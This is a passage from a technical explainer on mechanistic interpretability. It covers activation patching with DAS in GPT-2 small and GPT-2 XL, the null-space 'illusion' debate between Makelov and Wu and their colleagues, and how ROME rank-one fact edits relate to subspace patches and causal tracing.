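Here a positive logit difference favours the correct name over the repeated one, and the reported figures are averages over the test patches. An FLDD of 0% means that the patch had no effect, and 100% means that it left the two names equally likely. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name, as a successful patch of the position signal should make it do. A negative value means that the patch made the model more confident in the correct name. (A table caption in the conference version describes this scale the wrong way round, but the numbers are the same.)

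For a prompt with a logit difference of 3.3, the odds in favour of the correct name are about 27 to 1. At an FLDD of 50%, the odds fall to about 5 to 1.

### Splitting each direction in two

Patching $v_{\text{MLP}}$ appears modestly successful when judged by FLDD alone. It removes 46.7% of the logit difference, a large share for one direction in one layer. To check how the direction works, Makelov and colleagues split it into its projections onto the null space and row space of $W_{out}$, rescaled each to length 1, and patched along each separately. They also patched the whole layer.

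If the network uses $v_{\text{MLP}}$ to transmit the position signal, the difference between the prompts has to pass through $W_{out}$, so it must lie at least partly in the row space. Removing the null-space part should then preserve most of the effect. If $v_{\text{MLP}}$ instead combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one, the activation along the row-space part barely differs between the prompts, and patching that part alone should have very little effect. For example, if we treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the three-unit network as the component, the row-space part of $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ is $h_2$, and patching $h_2$ changed nothing.

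Patching the null-space part of an MLP direction must have exactly zero effect, so that measurement only checks the code. Patching the whole layer shows whether the layer's natural response to the order of the names affects the answer. If patching the row-space part had a strong effect but patching the whole layer did not, other directions in the row space would have to be cancelling that effect, and the layer might contain two opposing signals that both reach the residual stream.

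The results for both locations were:

| What is patched | FLDD, MLP | Interchange accuracy, MLP | FLDD, residual stream | Interchange accuracy, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| whole component | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, removing the null-space part of the learned direction reduces the effect of patching from 46.7% to 13.5%, even though the later layers never receive anything from the null space. Patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name, which is the opposite of the intended effect. In the residual stream, patching the learned direction, its row-space part or the whole stream reverses the model's preference, though the learned direction does so more strongly than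 the whole stream.

The remaining 13.5% shows that the row-space part of $v_{\text{MLP}}$ is not perfectly dormant, but that part contributes less than this to the original patch. A patch uses its direction twice, so rescaling the part from its length of about 0.75 to length 1 multiplies its effect by $1/0.75^2$, or about 1.8. If the effects add up roughly linearly, the row-space part accounts for about 7.6 of the original 46.7 percentage points. The other 39 or so, about five sixths of the total, come from differences between the prompts that $W_{out}$ would normally discard.

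DAS can overfit, so they also trained it on prompts with only two names and a single template. The effect was then much larger on the training prompts than on the full range of names and templates. But overfitting can't explain $v_{\text{MLP}}$, which they trained on varied prompts and tested on unseen ones.

The layer's location seems to matter more than its MLP's learned weights. When DAS was run on every layer, the effect was largest in layer 8 and also high in the neighbouring layers, which still lie among the S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads. A suitable direction exists even when the layer 8 MLP's weights are replaced with random ones.

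### What the MLP adds to the residual stream

The split test measures the effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues also examined the layer's hidden activations, first by projecting them onto the two parts of $v_{\text{MLP}}$. ABB and BAB prompts were much further apart along the null-space part than along the row-space part. The hidden activations therefore contain information about the order of the names, but mostly in directions that the rest of the network never receives.

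Wu and colleagues caution against drawing causal conclusions from such projections, because activations can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little effect on the model's predictions. The null-space part of $v_{\text{MLP}}$ is an extreme example, since it correlates with the order of the names but provably has no effect on its own. The projections only show where the difference between the prompts lies. The split test provides the evidence that the patch turns this difference into a change in the output.

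Makelov and colleagues measured what the MLP layer adds to the residual stream along the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive. Without a patch, this contribution depends only weakly on the order of the names. After patching along $v_{\text{MLP}}$, the dependence is strong and has the opposite sign, as we would expect if each prompt had received the other order's signal. The S-Inhibition heads still write their ordinary signal during the patch, but the MLP layer adds a competing signal to the same stream. This matches the three-unit network, in which $h_3$ kept its base value while $h_2$ supplied a correction.

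### Why the residual-stream direction passes

The split test is harder to define for the residual stream. In the MLP, everything passes through $W_{out}$, but every later layer reads from the stream, and each direction in it can affect at least one of those layers. Makelov and colleagues therefore used the circuit to define a substitute. An attention head determines where to attend by multiplying the stream by a query matrix and comparing the result with vectors computed at other positions. Makelov and colleagues stacked the query matrices of the three Name Movers into one matrix, with a row space of 192 dimensions and a null space of 576. The null space is three quarters of the total, about the same proportion as in the MLP.

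Patching the null-space part of $v_{\text{resid}}$ still has a small effect (13.9%) because other heads can read from this null space. The comparison is also less independent than the one in the MLP, since it assumes that the three Name Movers are the main readers of the position signal.

A random direction would have about half its length in the 192-dimensional row space, while $v_{\text{resid}}$ has 91%. This suggests that DAS found something the Name Movers can read. A more specific check used the gradient of the Name Movers' attention, averaged over 2,000 prompts and the three heads. This gradient is the direction in the residual stream that most efficiently shifts their attention from one name to the other. A gradient normally describes only small changes, but the calculation from the stream to the attention scores is nearly linear, so the same direction should work for larger changes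 too.

The cosine similarity between this gradient direction and $v_{\text{resid}}$ is about 0.78, whereas for two random directions in 768 dimensions it would typically be around 0.03. DAS used only the model's final predictions, while the gradient calculation used the Name Movers' attention and involved no training on patches. The two methods still found similar directions, which is good evidence that the Name Movers read the position signal from roughly this direction.

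Patching the gradient direction itself gives an FLDD of 111.5%. Removing its null-space part lowers this to 106.5%. Makelov and colleagues suspect that $v_{\text{resid}}$ has a larger effect because it can also influence other heads, including the backup heads that behave somewhat like Name Movers.

They also projected the output of every attention head and MLP layer onto $v_{\text{resid}}$ to find which components write to it on unaltered prompts. Only the S-Inhibition heads produced different values for ABB and BAB prompts. So on ordinary inputs, the heads that should write the position signal do write to this direction, and the heads that should read the signal are sensitive to this direction. There is no such path through $v_{\text{MLP}}$, because the MLP layer writes almost nothing about the order of the names unless it is patched.

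The residual stream also has a structural advantage, because everything that earlier layers compute at the last token reaches later layers through it. An earlier component can't send the position signal around $v_{\text{resid}}$ the way the S-Inhibition heads send it around the MLP. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for subspaces at such bottlenecks.

Wu and colleagues, who include the inventors of DAS, reran the experiment and found a similar contrast, with an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They also located where the signal enters by learning directions at three points around layer 8. Accuracy was about 11% in the stream just before the layer, 48% in the output of its attention heads, and 69% in the stream after it. This agrees with the published circuit, in which two of the four S-Inhibition heads are in layer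 8.

### The 4.2% objection

Wu and colleagues accept these numbers but doubt that the MLP result is misleading. Patching $v_{\text{MLP}}$ makes the model give the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. They routinely see much higher values in their own work, such as about 85% for the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. On this view, the layer has no such structure, and a researcher using interchange accuracy would have correctly concluded this from the DAS result.

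They also think FLDD can exaggerate small changes. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50%, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

The example is valid, but it assumes a model that starts with almost no preference between the two names. On a typical test prompt, GPT-2 small favors the correct name by odds of about 27 to 1, and an FLDD of 46.7% reduces those odds to about 6 to 1. The model becomes clearly less confident, though its answer rarely changes.

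Makelov and colleagues reply that the position signal is spread over several components, with four heads that write it and three that are the main ones to read it. If effects are additive, three components that each had the effect of $v_{\text{MLP}}$ would have a combined FLDD of about 140%, which is enough to reverse the model's preference.

The rerun by Wu and colleagues provides some of the best support for this reply. They trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately, and every one had an interchange accuracy of about 0%, including those in the two S-Inhibition heads, which belong to the circuit. Even when they combined those two heads, accuracy stayed below 20%. A threshold on interchange accuracy would have rejected $v_{\text{MLP}}$, but it would also have rejected the individual heads that write the real signal. Detecting such partial contributions requires a measure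 like FLDD, and by that measure $v_{\text{MLP}}$ looks like a substantial part of the circuit until the split test.

### One dimension or a hundred

Another possible objection is that the MLP may represent the order of the names in a subspace of more than one dimension, and $v_{\text{MLP}}$ captures only a distorted part of it. If so, a search with more dimensions should find the rest, and the result should pass the split test.

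Makelov and colleagues also trained 100-dimensional subspaces at both locations. The effects were somewhat larger than with one dimension. FLDD rose to 62% in the MLP and 190% in the residual stream, and interchange accuracy rose to 13% and 89%, respectively.

They then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its null-space and row-space parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. For the residual stream, they used the query matrix of a single Name Mover, head 9 in layer 9. The new subspace contains the original one, so this patch replaces more of the activation with its source value. If the original subspace held part of a real representation, the additional dimensions should do little harm.

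In the MLP, however, the projection onto the larger subspace is the sum of a projection $P_{\text{null}}$ inside the null space and a projection $P_{\text{row}}$ inside the row space. The change in the layer's output is therefore

$$W_{out}(P_{\text{null}} + P_{\text{row}})\Delta = W_{out}P_{\text{row}}\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is again the difference between the source and base activations. Differences in the null space can no longer move the activation along the row space, because the patch now treats the two parts independently, as it did when it covered both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the three-unit network.

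With the larger subspace, the split reduced FLDD in the MLP from 62% to 17% and interchange accuracy from 13% to 2%. In the residual stream, FLDD was 200% and interchange accuracy was 86% after the split, almost the same as before. The extra dimensions gave DAS a slightly stronger patch in the MLP, but most of the patch's effect still depended on the null space.

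## Fact patches and rank-one fact edits

Patching $v_{\text{MLP}}$ in GPT-2 small shifted the odds between two names but rarely changed the answer. The effect is stronger in factual recall. Makelov and colleagues found directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, where patching very often makes the model swap one fact for another, such as placing the Colosseum in Paris. They also showed that such a patch has almost the same effect as a small edit to the layer's weights. This matters because researchers had used edits of that kind as evidence of where a model stores its facts.

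### Swapping one fact for another

The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual prompts that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Makelov and colleagues took its first 1,000 entries, kept the facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, and formed 40 pairs across eight relations, with both facts in a pair sharing a relation, such as the city where a landmark is located. They patched at the last token of the subject's name, where earlier work had found that the model retrieves the fact. They used DAS to train the direction to raise the logit of the source fact's object ("Paris") relative to the base fact's object ("Rome").

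The paper plots the success rate for each layer but doesn't list the values. Patching the learned direction very often makes the model output the source object. The effect disappears when only the direction's row-space part is patched, as in the split test on GPT-2 small. Patching the layer's entire hidden activation barely changes the logit difference between the two objects.

A patch counts as successful here only if the model outputs the new object, so Wu and colleagues' objection to the 4.2% in GPT-2 small doesn't apply. But the task is easier for DAS here, because each direction apparently has to work for only one pair of facts, whereas $v_{\text{MLP}}$ had to work for names and sentences that it was not trained on. These patches are therefore better evidence that a layer can change the answer than that it contains a general representation of cities.

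The null-space part of each learned direction consistently had high cosine similarity with $\Delta$, the difference between the two activations, as the algebra predicts for a single pair of prompts.

### How ROME edits a fact

Meng and colleagues first looked for where facts are stored, using causal tracing, a variant of activation patching. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually stopped GPT-2 XL from giving the right answer, and then restored one activation at a time to its value from the run without noise. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

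From this they inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name. To test the idea, they devised Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact by changing the down-projection of a single MLP layer. ROME treats $W_{out}$ as a memory that maps keys to values. To move the Colosseum to Paris, it works as follows:

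1. Compute a key $k$ for the Colosseum by averaging the layer's hidden activation at the last token of the name over texts with different random openings.
2. Find a value $z$ by gradient descent. This is a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Colosseum is a".
3. Change $W_{out}$ so that it maps $k$ to $z$.

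The last step has a closed form:

$$W_{out}' = W_{out} + ab^\top, \qquad a = z - W_{out}k, \qquad b = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}k}{k^\top \Sigma^{-1}k}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products between the activations of pairs of hidden neurons, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Since $b \cdot k = 1$, the edited matrix maps $k$ to $W_{out}k + a = z$. The edit is called rank-one because every column of $ab^\top$ is a multiple of the same vector $a$.

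Any $b$ with $b \cdot k = 1$ would insert the fact, so the choice of $b$ only affects the layer's output on other text. For a hidden activation $x$, the edit adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to that output. Makelov and colleagues prove that ROME's $b$ minimises the variance of this addition if activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. The variance is $\|a\|^2\, b^\top \Sigma b$, and minimising it subject to $b \cdot k = 1$ requires $\Sigma b$ to be proportional to $k$, which gives the formula above.

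### From a patch to an edit

A patch along $v$ adds $(v \cdot \Delta)\,W_{out}v$ to the layer's output, and an edit adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$. Each term is a fixed vector in the residual stream, scaled by a number computed from activations. The main difference is that the edit uses $b$ to compute the number and $a$ to set the direction added, while the patch uses $v$ for both.

Given a patch, we can therefore write down an edit that does the same thing. Let $\text{act}_B$ be the base activation at the patched token, and choose

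$$a = (v \cdot \Delta)\,W_{out}v, \qquad b \cdot \text{act}_B = 1.$$

On the base prompt, the edit then adds the same vector as the patch at that token, $(b \cdot \text{act}_B)\,a = (v \cdot \Delta)\,W_{out}v$. With $\text{act}_B$ as the key, ROME's formula gives the $b$ that changes the layer's output least on other inputs.

The three-unit network shows what such an edit changes. Treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the component, with output weights $(0, 2)$, and take the patch along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from input 3 into input 1. Then $v \cdot \Delta = \sqrt{2}$ and $W_{out}v = \sqrt{2}$, so $a = 2$. The base activation is $(1, 0)$, so we can choose $b = (1, 0)$. The edited weights are

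$$(0, 2) + 2\,(1, 0) = (2, 2).$$

On input 1, the component now contributes 2 and $h_3$ still contributes 1, which gives the desired output of 3. The edit has connected $h_1$, which previously had no effect, to the output.

Unlike a patch, the edit is permanent. The edited network returns $3x$ on every input $x$, so it gives 9 on input 3. In a language model, an edit applies at every token of every text, so it could in principle interfere with the answer it was meant to produce. Makelov and colleagues converted their fact patches into edits to check whether this happens. The success rates and logit differences of the edits closely tracked those of the patches.

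### From an edit to a subspace intervention

The other direction works only approximately. An ordinary patch uses a vector of length 1, which limits how much it can add to the output, while $a$ and $b$ can have any length. Makelov and colleagues therefore allowed $v$ to have any length and replaced the source activation with zero, so the intervention becomes

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - (v \cdot x)\,v.$$

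They chose zero because the edit's average contribution is zero if activations have mean zero, and the intervention should match that average.

This changes the layer's output by $-(v \cdot x)\,W_{out}v$. For it to imitate a ROME edit, $W_{out}v$ has to point along $a$, which means that $v$ has the form

$$v = \alpha\,W_{out}^{+}a + u, \qquad W_{out}u = 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $W_{out}^{+}a$ is the shortest vector that $W_{out}$ maps to $a$. The intervention then adds $-\alpha\,(v \cdot x)\,a$, compared with $(b \cdot x)\,a$ for the edit. What remains is to make $-\alpha\,(v \cdot x)$ close to $b \cdot x$ on typical activations, mostly by choosing $u$. This vector plays the part of the disconnected direction and determines how strongly each activation triggers the intervention, while $W_{out}^{+}a$ supplies the push towards the new object.

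To compare the two interventions, Makelov and colleagues ran ROME on their CounterFact pairs, replacing the object of one fact in each pair with the object of the other. They measured the rewrite score, which is the increase in the new object's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a score of 1 means the model becomes certain of the new object. They also compared the directions of $v$ and $b$, and the total variance each intervention adds to the layer's output. In layers 20 to 35, the interventions were very similar by all of these measures.

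Removing $u$ reduced every rewrite score to below 0.001, which means an object with a probability of 1% would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point. Some of this dependence on $u$ is built into the construction, because the row-space part of $v$ has to be a multiple of $W_{out}^{+}a$ and only $u$ is free to pick out the subject. But ROME's $b$ has no such restriction, and in these layers it points almost along the same line as $v$. This suggests that ROME's edit also responds to the subject mainly through directions that $W_{out}$ discarded before the edit.

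These tests cover the rewritten fact and the overall disturbance to the layer. Makelov and colleagues note that a fuller evaluation would also check other facts that should change with the edited one.

### Edits succeed where tracing finds no fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already found a puzzling result about ROME. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where the fact is stored. They tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalls correctly. For each fact, they compared the causal tracing effect in a layer with the rewrite score after editing that layer.

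ROME's average rewrite score was 99% in layer 6, its default, and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. That exception is unsurprising, since no later attention head can carry the change from the subject to the end of the prompt. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 in layer 6 and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

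The scores were so close to the maximum that the tracing effect had little variation to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failure in the last layer. But the result doesn't depend on ROME alone. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

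They suggested that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. This surprised them, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it. The equivalence between patches and edits explains this more specifically. An edit needs hidden activations that distinguish the subject from others, a vector $a$ that pushes the later layers towards the new object, and attention heads that have not yet read from the subject's position. A layer can meet these conditions even if it plays no part in recalling the fact, and general properties of MLP layers should make this common.

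The measurements support this explanation best for GPT-2 XL, and applying it to GPT-J is an extrapolation. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of correlation in GPT-2 XL. Layers 20 to 35 come after that model's tracing peak at layer 15, so they include layers where successful edits need explaining.

This doesn't count against ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model, and building a new route from the subject to "Paris" is a legitimate way to do so. But the edit's success doesn't show that the old route, the one to "Rome", ran through the same layer. In the three-unit network, we changed the output by editing the weight of $h_1$, although the signal had always passed through $h_3$. The lack of correlation doesn't refute causal tracing either. Hase and colleagues think that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, which is a different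 question from where best to change it.

### Editing and localisation since 2025

The problem also occurs outside factual knowledge and MLP layers. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in the attention heads of Alpaca-7B, using a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. An earlier method had selected 16 of the model's 1,024 heads by how well their activations separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the answers more truthful, and the same procedure was much less effective on random heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). This looked like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

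Wang and Veitch then trained the best rank-one edit they could find for each set of heads. Random sets of 16 heads now often did as well as the selected set, and both came close to fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the unrestricted fine-tuning. None of the five had separated true from false answers well. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

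A rank-one fact edit probably does not need a null space. Each head writes 128 output dimensions to a stream of 4,096, so its output matrix need not discard anything. The edit can still link any direction that varies with the input to any direction that changes the output, because it reads and writes with separate vectors. Edits are therefore even weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than patches, which must read and write along the same direction.

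For facts, the choice of layer still matters, but tracing is a poor guide to it. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared editing every fact in one well-chosen layer with editing each fact in its own best layer, using a variant of ROME. On WikiBio, the hardest of their datasets, they obtained these rewrite accuracies:

| Layer edited | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
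|---|---|---|
| best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| best single layer for all facts | 0.826 | 0.854 |
| layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.682 |

The comparison somewhat favours the single layer because it was selected on the test facts. In a separate experiment, layers selected on other data transferred well to the test facts.

The gap can be much smaller. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to the last three layers of Gemma3 succeeded 94.77% of the time, compared with 95.22% for layers chosen by tracing and 96.00% for layers chosen separately for each input.

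Part of the difficulty may be that tracing can locate the same fact in different layers when the prompt is reworded. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing places the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but in layer 12 or 20 for two other wordings. A noisy measure of location would correlate poorly with edit success even if location and success were related.

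At a coarser scale, tracing and editing agree better. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Tracing and editing both identified early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring edits directly. Other recent methods still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select a range of layers for each model, although instruction tuning moved the tracing peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to edit different layers for different forms of a rule. In GPT-J, the peaks were in layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions and in layers 13–15 for individual instances.

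An intervention gives stronger evidence of where a fact is stored when intervening elsewhere has no effect. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports this for a network with an explicit memory made of separate modules. For each fact, one module receives a weight of 0.93 to 0.98 when the network reads from the memory, and intervening on a different module leaves recall intact.

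## Whether these subspaces are illusions or distributed representations

In some MLP layers of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, patching one direction changes the model's answer, or at least shifts the odds, while patching the whole layer does not. Makelov and colleagues call such directions illusions, while Wu and colleagues regard them as an ordinary feature of distributed representations, which are spread over many neurons. Both groups expect these directions to be common and agree on the algebra, but they disagree about what a successful patch reveals and how strong the evidence from real language models is.

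The two groups of authors overlap. Atticus Geiger, an inventor of DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it criticises, and each group thanks members of the other for comments on drafts.

### Why a layer in the middle should contain such a direction

To argue that these directions are common, Makelov and colleagues consider an MLP layer between two other components, A and B, such as the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers in the name-completion task. A writes a feature into the residual stream along a unit vector $f$, B reads it from there, and the MLP layer plays no part. They assume that the feature has two values, that activations along $f$ separate them, and that switching the value along $f$ affects the output in the same way as switching the feature in the prompt. They then argue that the MLP layer's hidden activations should contain both a dormant direction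 that can drive the output and a disconnected direction that carries the feature.

The dormant direction comes from $W_{out}$. If this matrix has full rank, its outputs cover every direction in the residual stream, so some hidden vector produces $f$, and the shortest is $W_{out}^{+}f$. In GPT-2 small, $W_{out}$ has full rank in all 12 layers, and even its weakest directions mostly pass on a signal of reasonable strength. Moving the hidden activation along $W_{out}^{+}f$ therefore makes the layer write the same kind of signal that A writes.

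The disconnected direction requires the feature to reach the null space of $W_{out}$. The first part of an MLP layer, a normalisation step followed by the input matrix, is approximately linear and preserves the feature. The nonlinear function that follows could destroy it. To check this, Makelov and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 web texts and sampled 250 sets of four tokens from each. Let $x_i$ be the input to the nonlinear function at token $i$, and $z_i$ the part of its output that lies in the null space. They tested whether

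$$(z_i - z_j)\cdot(z_k - z_l) \approx \lambda\,(x_i - x_j)\cdot(x_k - x_l)$$

for some positive number $\lambda$. This relation explained about 80% of the variance or more in every layer except the first.

If the relation held exactly, any two groups of activations that are linearly separable before the nonlinear function would remain linearly separable in the null space. The proof takes the separating direction with the widest margin, which is a weighted sum of differences $x_i - x_j$ between activations, and replaces each difference with the corresponding $z_i - z_j$. This multiplies every inner product by $\lambda$, so the new sum separates the transformed activations.

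The relation is only approximate, so a weak feature could still get lost. Makelov and colleagues therefore also tested random directions in the residual stream. A linear regression on the hidden activations predicted the stream's component along each direction, explaining 71% of the variance on average. In another test, they shifted the stream forward or backward along a random direction and trained a linear classifier to detect which way. It was right 87% of the time when the shift was 1% of the activation's length, and 99.6% of the time when it was 10%. Both tests used the full hidden activations, so the evidence about the null space specifically comes from the inner products.

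### Existence and size

The argument is better at showing that a suitable direction exists than that patching it has a large effect. If we scale $W_{out}^{+}f$ to length 1 and combine it in equal parts with a disconnected direction $v_{\text{disc}}$, the patch adds

$$\frac{v_{\text{disc}} \cdot \Delta}{2\,\|W_{out}^{+}f\|}\; f$$

to the residual stream, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the source and base activations. To imitate the feature fully, this has to match the difference that A's own signal makes along $f$. A classifier can separate two groups of prompts by a very small gap, but a small gap also makes $v_{\text{disc}} \cdot \Delta$ small. The hidden activations could thus encode the feature almost perfectly while the patch barely changes the output.

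The direction $W_{out}^{+}f$ must also be dormant, which requires that the layer's ordinary output hardly depend on the feature. This is an assumption, though a plausible one for a layer outside the circuit. In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues call the whole argument informal and say they do not prove it.

Their overfitting test with two names and one template supports the condition that the layer must lie between A and B. They had expected DAS to find a working direction in every layer, but the effect was small at best outside the layers around the S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads. So a wide MLP layer is not enough, even with very little data to fit. The feature must also be passing through the residual stream to a component that reads it.

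### An MLP with random weights

The argument doesn't require the MLP layer to have learned anything, so the same kind of direction should exist in an MLP with random weights. Makelov and colleagues tested this at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They drew random weights and biases, scaled so that the random MLP's output matched the real layer's in size. Replacing the real MLP might have made the model produce nonsense, so they left it in place and computed the random one alongside it. They then used DAS to train a direction in the random MLP's hidden activations. For each patch, they calculated the resulting change in the random MLP's output and added only that change to the real layer's output.

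The resulting direction reduced the logit difference more than $v_{\text{MLP}}$ did. They concluded that $v_{\text{MLP}}$ depends more on the layer's position in the network than on its contents.

This experiment is perhaps the strongest evidence on their side. Without a patch, the random MLP adds nothing to the model's computation, so the model cannot be using the direction that DAS found in it. Patching that direction still shifts the answer as if it carried the order of the names, so a successful patch alone can't establish that a model uses a direction. The experiment doesn't prove that the model ignores $v_{\text{MLP}}$, since the real layer could have learned something that a random one lacks. But it removes the main reason for thinking that the model uses $v_{\text{MLP}}$, and Wu and colleagues don't discuss it.

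### Does the split test reject genuine directions?

Wu and colleagues focus instead on how Makelov and colleagues identify an illusion. Wu and colleagues define the "illusion effect" as the difference between patching a direction and patching only its row-space part, and argue that a direction can show this effect even if everyone agrees it is genuine.

Their example is $h_3$ in the three-unit network, the unit that carries the input to the output. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, and $h_3$ is the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which splits into a null-space part $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and a row-space part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching $h_3$ gives the correct output of 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching only the row-space part gives 1.8, which loses 80% of the effect, so $h_3$ would also count as an illusion by this standard.

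However, the loss occurs only because they leave the row-space part at its reduced length. Its squared length is 0.2, and a patch uses its direction twice, so the effect shrinks to 20%. Makelov and colleagues rescale the part to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say that rescaling would make the illusion effect even larger, but in fact it removes it. The rescaled direction is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and the difference between the hidden states is $(4, 0, 4)$. The patch therefore changes the output by

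$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{5}} \cdot \sqrt{5} = 4,$$

from 1 to 5, exactly as patching $h_3$ does.

So $h_3$ passes the test, but so does the suspect direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The network has only one output, so its row space is a line. Every direction outside the null space therefore has the same row-space part after rescaling, and the test gives the same result for all of them. The test distinguishes the two directions only if we treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as one component and $h_3$ as another. The row-space part of the suspect direction is then $h_2$, which has no effect when patched, while $h_3$ has no null-space part to remove. The counterexample fails as stated, but it shows how much the split test depends on what we count as one component.

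### Ordinary patches also involve the null space

Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that some overlap with the null space is normal. Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary on real inputs, and there is no reason to expect this variation to exclude the directions that the next matrix discards. In their view, an illusion, as Makelov and colleagues define it, arises whenever the patched direction overlaps with the null space, and essentially only in that case. Standard patches that nobody considers suspicious would then also count as illusions.

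In GPT-2 small, an MLP neuron's axis has on average three quarters of its squared length in the null space of $W_{out}$. If overlap with the null space were enough to make a patch misleading, almost every single-neuron patch would be misleading.

A direction must overlap with the null space to fail the split test, since a direction entirely in the row space has no null-space part to remove. But overlap isn't sufficient. When we patch a direction $r$ in the row space, the projection $r \cdot \Delta$ depends only on $W_{out}\Delta$, the difference that the layer passes on. The split test therefore checks whether that difference is enough to produce the effect, and a direction fails only when its effect relies on differences that $W_{out}$ would have discarded. Suppose two prompts differ in the activation of only one neuron. The neuron's axis may lie mostly in the null space, but patching its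 rescaled row-space part has exactly the same effect as patching the neuron itself, so the axis passes the test.

Whole-layer patches also change the null-space part of the activation, but $W_{out}$ maps that change to zero, so it has no effect. A misleading patch turns a difference in the null space into a change in the row space, which neither the whole-layer patch nor the patch on that single neuron does.

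Wu and colleagues also say that patches, by construction, operate on the data-induced submanifold. The base and source activations do lie on it, but a mixture of the two can lie off it, as happened with both patches in the three-unit network.

### Criticism of the experiments

Wu and colleagues consider the evidence from trained language models weak. They point to the low interchange accuracy of $v_{\text{MLP}}$ and criticise the factual recall experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.

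With only one pair, DAS can succeed by matching a trivial program that ignores the base prompt and always returns the source's answer. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could do this and that none would meaningfully explain how the model recalls facts. They would train DAS on many examples and test it on others, so that the direction has to generalise.

This is a good objection to anyone who claims that such a direction represents a city, but Makelov and colleagues claim the opposite, that a patch can change the fact without any such representation. The name-completion experiment also meets the standard that Wu and colleagues set, since $v_{\text{MLP}}$ also works on unseen prompts. The complaint about overfitting still has some merit, because according to the conference version, which Geiger co-authored, the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

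Wu and colleagues reran the name-completion experiment with 200 pairs of prompts and also trained directions in the input and output of each MLP layer. In layer 8, interchange accuracy was 0% at both the input and the output, compared with 4% in the hidden activations. They take this to mean that MLP layers carry hardly any information about name position.

Patching the hidden activations and patching the MLP's output give slightly different results, as expected if the hidden-activation patch relies on disconnected and dormant directions. If the hidden activations normally passed the signal on, a direction in the output should also be able to transfer it. A patch on the output cannot use differences in the null space of $W_{out}$, because $W_{out}$ removes them.

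In layer 8, by contrast, a direction across all the attention heads worked far better than a direction in any one head. When Wu and colleagues left out one head at a time, accuracy fell most without head 6 or head 10, the two S-Inhibition heads in that layer. The pattern was similar for the name the model should output. Head 9 in layer 9, the strongest Name Mover, had 0% accuracy alone, and it took up to 11 of the layer's 12 heads to come close to the maximum.

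Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small processes this information in a very distributed way. That seems right for the heads, where each part has little effect alone but the parts together have a large one. In the MLP, however, one direction has a larger effect than the whole layer, so the results for the heads don't explain the MLP result.

### Cancellation and sparse circuits

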